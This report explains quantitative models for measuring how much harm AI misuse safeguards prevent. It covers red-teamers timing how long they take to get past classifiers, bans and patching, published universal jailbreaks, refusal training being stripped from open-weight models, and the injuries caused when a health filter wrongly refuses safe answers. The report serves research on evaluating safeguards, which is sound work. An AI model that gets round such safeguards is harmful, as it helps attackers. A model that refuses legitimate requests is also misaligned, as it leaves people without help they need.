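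In the model, safeguards protect people by slowing attackers down. Someone who has to trick a classifier before every answer takes longer to finish a dangerous project and may give up. Clymer and colleagues count a project as an attempt if a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 works on it for more than two weeks.

The table lists the inputs, with invented values for an unspecified kind of misuse. A unit of damage could be a sum of money or a number of injuries.

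| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts' judgment | 100 |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Experts' judgment | 20 units |
| f(t) | How long people keep trying | Experts' judgment | Half stop after 4 weeks, 30 percent after 12, 20 percent after 24 |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t weeks with no assistant | Experts' judgment | See next table |
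| p_pre(t) | The same with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities | See next table |
| Q | Requests per week to the unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests | 10 |
| E(r) | Additional time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-teamers' attacks on the guarded assistant | One week per ten requests |

The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The integral takes that average over people who give up at different times:

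No assistant: R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Unguarded assistant: R(pre) = aD ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

Guarded assistant: R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Uplift of the guarded assistant = R(post) − R(none)

Nobody has to estimate p_post, the chance of success with the guarded assistant, directly. The model derives it from the unguarded curve and the red-teamers' results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

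This means that a person who has obtained the same r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards. In the example, 60 requests take 6 weeks with the unguarded assistant and 12 weeks with the guarded one, because getting around the safeguards takes another 6. A person therefore has the same chance of success after 12 weeks with the guarded assistant as after 6 weeks with the unguarded one.

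| Person gives up after | Share of people | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50 percent | 0 percent | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| 12 weeks | 30 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 24 weeks | 20 percent | 8 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Average | | 2.2 percent | 9.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
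| Damage per year | | 44 units | 190 units | 58 units |

The safeguards reduce damage from 190 to 58 units a year, preventing 132 units, a preventable fraction of 69 percent. The guarded assistant still adds 14 units to the 44 that people would cause without it.

The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant. It should use p_none, as this report does, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none for this purpose just above the formula. The printed version would put the risk with no assistant at 190 units and the uplift at 58 − 190, or −132. A developer would conclude that releasing the guarded assistant makes the world safer, when it adds 14 units of damage.

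### What the delay leaves out

The model can also underestimate the risk when safeguards are very effective. If getting around them took two weeks per ten requests instead of one, every project would take three times as long as with the unguarded assistant. With a 5 percent chance of success after 8 weeks with the unguarded assistant, the equations give a yearly risk of 26 units, less than the 44 with no assistant. This can't be right, because people could stop using the assistant and do as well as they would have without it.

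The error comes from assuming that people make the same requests in the same order no matter how long the safeguards delay them. A simple correction is to replace p_post with p_none wherever p_none is higher. The guarded risk then never falls below 44.

People can also differ widely around the same average delay. Suppose half of them know a jailbreak that takes no time and the other half need two weeks per ten requests, so the average is still one week. The first half cause damage at the unguarded rate of 190 units a year. The second half are more effective without the assistant and cause 44 units a year. The overall risk is 117 units, and the guarded assistant adds 73 instead of 14. Clymer and colleagues allow for such differences by treating E(r) as a random variable, with a separate curve for each red-teamer, and a developer who averaged the curves would lose that information.

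Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But the assistant's advice might also make a successful attack more destructive. If each success with the guarded assistant caused 30 units of damage instead of 20, the guarded risk would be 87 units and the uplift 43, three times as high. The assumption can also overstate the uplift. If the safeguards reliably block one step that people can't complete by themselves, an attacker with unlimited time may get no further than without the assistant.

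The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, but that number may change too. An assistant that makes a crime look easy may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried it. If there were 150 attempts a year with the unguarded assistant, 110 with the guarded one and 100 with no assistant, the risks would be 285, 64 and 44. The safeguards would then prevent 221 units instead of 132, partly because fewer people would attempt the crime.

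AI agents make this assumption even less reliable because they can work without a person. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of cyberattacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of attackers. Agents may also finish in much less than two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into the British government's hardest simulated network. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that require few requests, and leave fast-moving threats to future work.

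They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend choosing inputs that overstate the risk. Overstating the risk is sensible when a developer is deciding whether to release an assistant, but it can also exaggerate the benefit of safeguards. If the developer cautiously doubles the assumed number of attempts, the guarded assistant's uplift rises from 14 to 28 units, and the harm that the safeguards seem to prevent rises from 132 to 264. Anyone claiming a benefit should therefore repeat the calculation with low estimates of the unguarded risk.

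### Bans and patches

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately from the other safeguards. Instead of banning red-teamers during the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a fixed amount of time to their score. Real bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more by chance. The added time still gives them a reason to avoid bans, because their pay depends on getting answers quickly.

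A second red team measures how much time to add for each ban. Its members try to open new accounts despite the company's identity checks, and experts estimate how much faster someone might do so illegally, such as by using a stolen identity. Suppose the second team needs a week to replace an account and attackers lose one account every 20 requests. In the example, bans then cause half a week of the delay per ten requests, and tricking the classifiers causes the other half.

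Converting a ban into lost time lets the developer add it to the other delays, but doesn't capture all of the ban's effects. Some banned users may give up for good, especially if the developer also reports them to the police, and others may move to a competitor within minutes. To include these effects, the developer would have to change its assumptions about how long people keep trying or how well they do without the assistant.

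The test also has to account for patching, because the hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day before having to do practical work, so a jailbreak might stop working before they need it again. A red-teamer has no practical work to do and could use the same jailbreak for every test question within an hour, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first.

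### When a jailbreak becomes public

Safeguards that work at release may fail later, for example because someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by giving each attempt a random starting date and picking a day on which all the safeguards stop working. From then on, everyone continues from the point they had reached, but at the unguarded rate.

In the example, someone who has worked for 12 weeks with the guarded assistant has a 3 percent chance of success. If the jailbreak appears that day, they need only 6 more weeks, instead of 12, to reach 10 percent. The danger rises gradually because nobody can make up all the lost time at once.

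In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. They conclude that a developer who promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. To notice the problem, the developer has to keep red-teaming after release, which includes searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks.

The three-month figure comes from example settings, not data. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, although news of one might. The margin would disappear with a more capable assistant. If everything happened four times as fast, the risk would exceed the limit after about three weeks, before the month was over.

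### Harm that occurs anyway and harm the filter causes

The health assistant's users mostly want to avoid harm, so their persistence is less of a problem for its filter than what they do after a refusal. They may find the same bad advice elsewhere, or go without good advice that the filter blocked by mistake.

Suppose that the trial behind the assistant's figures followed each person for one month. It found 65 fewer injuries per 100,000 conversations with the filter, after counting people who were turned away and quickly guessed a dose. The researchers then extend the follow-up to a year. They find that 13 of the 65 people whom the filter had protected later got the same dangerous advice from another source and were injured. Another 8 people came to harm because the filter had refused to give them a safe answer, for example because they stopped taking a medicine they needed. The net benefit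 is:

65 − 13 − 8 = 44 per 100,000 conversations

If there are no further injuries without the filter, the risks over the year are 100 without it and 56 with it, so the preventable fraction falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the risk of ordinary searching also stays at 20, the guarded assistant adds 36 harms instead of 15 to that risk.

These corrections apply only to harms that the original estimate left out. A trial that followed everyone for a year from the start would have found a difference of 44, and subtracting 13 and 8 again would wrongly reduce it to 23. An offline test or a replay of blocked requests nearly always needs both corrections, because it ends when the assistant answers or refuses.

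The share of harm that moves elsewhere depends on how much people want the answer. In the example, it is 13 out of 65, or 20 percent, because most people asking about a dose won't try three other chatbots. Among people planning an attack, it could be close to 100 percent if another product can help them equally well.

Harm from wrongful refusals is easy to overlook because the usual statistics make it look small. The health assistant's filter blocks 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations, and 230 of those would have led to safe answers. Because about 99,200 answers are safe, the false positive rate is only 0.23 percent. But if those 230 refusals lead to the 8 additional injuries, they offset about an eighth of the 65 prevented harms.

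A stricter filter could therefore cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose a new setting stops 20 of the 30 dangerous answers that still reach users. One dangerous answer in ten causes an injury, so this prevents at most 2 injuries. If the setting also blocks another 200 safe answers, and these refusals are as harmful as the first 230, it causes about 7 injuries.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), by Kumar, Birur and colleagues at the guardrail company Enkrypt AI, proposes that any attempt to let fewer harmful answers through must make answers less useful or the system harder to use. Changing a filter's threshold generally involves this trade-off, but a better filter can avoid it, as Anthropic's new biology classifier for Fable 5 seems to have done.

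### How long the protection lasts

An attacker's most obvious alternative to a guarded model is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why safeguards rarely keep working after a model's weights are released. Monitoring, classifiers and bans only work while the developer controls access, and people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a guarded one, an attacker can avoid the safeguards by switching to it.

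This happened with cyberattacks in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group that included trusted cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open-weight models.

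The typical lag between closed and open-weight models depends on the ability measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of model performance and found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For cyber abilities, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 performed like the best closed models of six to seven months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that finding to October 2026 and lists an estimate, published in May, of a four-month average lag in general ability.

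Raschka's 93-day figure measures how old the best open-weight model's abilities are, not how long safeguards protected anyone. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on November 4. From that day, anyone could download a model with the same general ability and no safeguards, so the protection lasted 64 days. The gap grew to 93 days only because another 29 days passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release, but this adds no protection while attackers can download Kimi.

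Even 64 days is a rough guide, because two models with the same overall score can differ in the ability that matters for a particular harm. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on individual cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on attacks against simulated networks. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. Its previous estimates for 2025 were six to ten months, so the time available to prepare seems to be shrinking. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. A long attack run cost about $85 with two of the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

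In the misuse example, the safeguards prevent 132 units of damage a year, or 11 a month. To add the lag, suppose that an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months and all attackers switch to it at once. Over two years, the safeguards then prevent about 66 of the 380 units that unguarded use would cause, or 17 percent instead of 69. If only half the attackers switch, the safeguards prevent 43 percent.

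Defenders can turn a temporary delay into lasting protection by fixing flaws before attackers can use them. But publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start of several months therefore protects users much less if they receive updates late.

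An unguarded rival also raises the baseline for uplift. Once it is available, people without the guarded assistant would cause 190 units of damage a year instead of 44. The guarded assistant then adds nothing to the damage, so its developer could report zero uplift even though the world has become much more dangerous.

Developers may see substitution as a reason to drop their own safeguards, which could increase total harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry over time. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and attackers use whichever is unguarded. Damage is 58 units a year if both companies have safeguards and 190 if either has none. Each company's safeguards prevent nothing while the other has none, but together they would prevent 132 units a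 year. A claim about substitution should therefore state what the evaluator assumed about other companies' safeguards.

### Working backwards from a limit on harm

Instead of asking how much harm a given safeguard prevents, Anterola and colleagues ask how well safeguards must work to keep harm below a chosen limit. They estimate the harm that would result if anyone could use a model through a public interface, and then calculate the largest share of that exposure that could remain:

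Largest allowable exposure = harm limit / expected harm with public access

Their central case is a model with Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. They divide cybercrime into ten types and, for each type, multiply the number of additional attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume that AI adds 5,000 attempts a year, 60 percent succeed and each success costs $4 million, which comes to $12 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

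With a limit of $1 billion, the largest allowable exposure is 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent of public access, so the safeguards would need a preventable fraction of at least 98.5 percent. A limit of $500 million would allow 0.74 percent of public access. A layer that matched the 94.9 percent from Anthropic's test on fixed prompts would still leave about $3.5 billion in harm, and probably more if attackers adapted.

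All these figures depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues therefore put the allowable exposure between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. For the $1 billion limit alone, the interval gives a range of about 0.7 to 7.4 percent.

That range leaves out other sources of uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of additional attacks themselves, and they count no benefit from defenders using the same AI. About 73 percent of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI works best. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the allowable exposure would rise to 3.3 percent. The $1 billion limit is also a loose reference point, because the California law it comes from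 applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

The next question is whether any way of releasing a model meets the target. Anterola and colleagues assumed how much exposure each would leave.

| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, compared with public access | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 200 percent | $135.8 billion |
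| Anyone, through a public interface | 100 percent | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 45 to 60 percent, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1 to 9 percent, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |

Vetted access seems to meet the $1 billion limit easily, but Anterola and colleagues stress that the exposure figures are their own guesses and that an audit would have to replace them with measurements. The conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that the criminals behind ransomware and data theft at large companies keep 0.9 percent of their access. If these criminals kept 5 percent, for instance by using front companies, the expected harm would be about $1.05 billion, just above the limit.

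They also give a formula that shows what an auditor would need to measure:

Exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Suppose that vetting lets in 5 percent of attackers, filters leave them half of the model's useful abilities, rate limits halve the number of attacks, and monitoring misses half of what remains. The product is about 0.6 percent. Leakage covers routes around all these controls, such as stolen accounts or weights. If it adds 1 percentage point, the exposure is 1.6 percent and the model misses the target. Perfect vetting could remove only the 0.6 percent, so this company should work on its security first. Multiplying the four factors assumes that attackers who pass the vetting are no better than others at evading the filters and monitors, which is doubtful.

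Meeting the target would not limit the harm for long if an equally capable open-weight model followed. Suppose one appears after six months, and harm then rises to the rate for downloadable weights whatever the first company does. With safeguards that exactly meet the target, harm would be $0.5 billion in the first half of the year and $67.9 billion in the second. Without them, it would be about $34 billion and $67.9 billion. The safeguards would prevent about a third of the year's harm, and improving them further could prevent at most another $0.5 billion.
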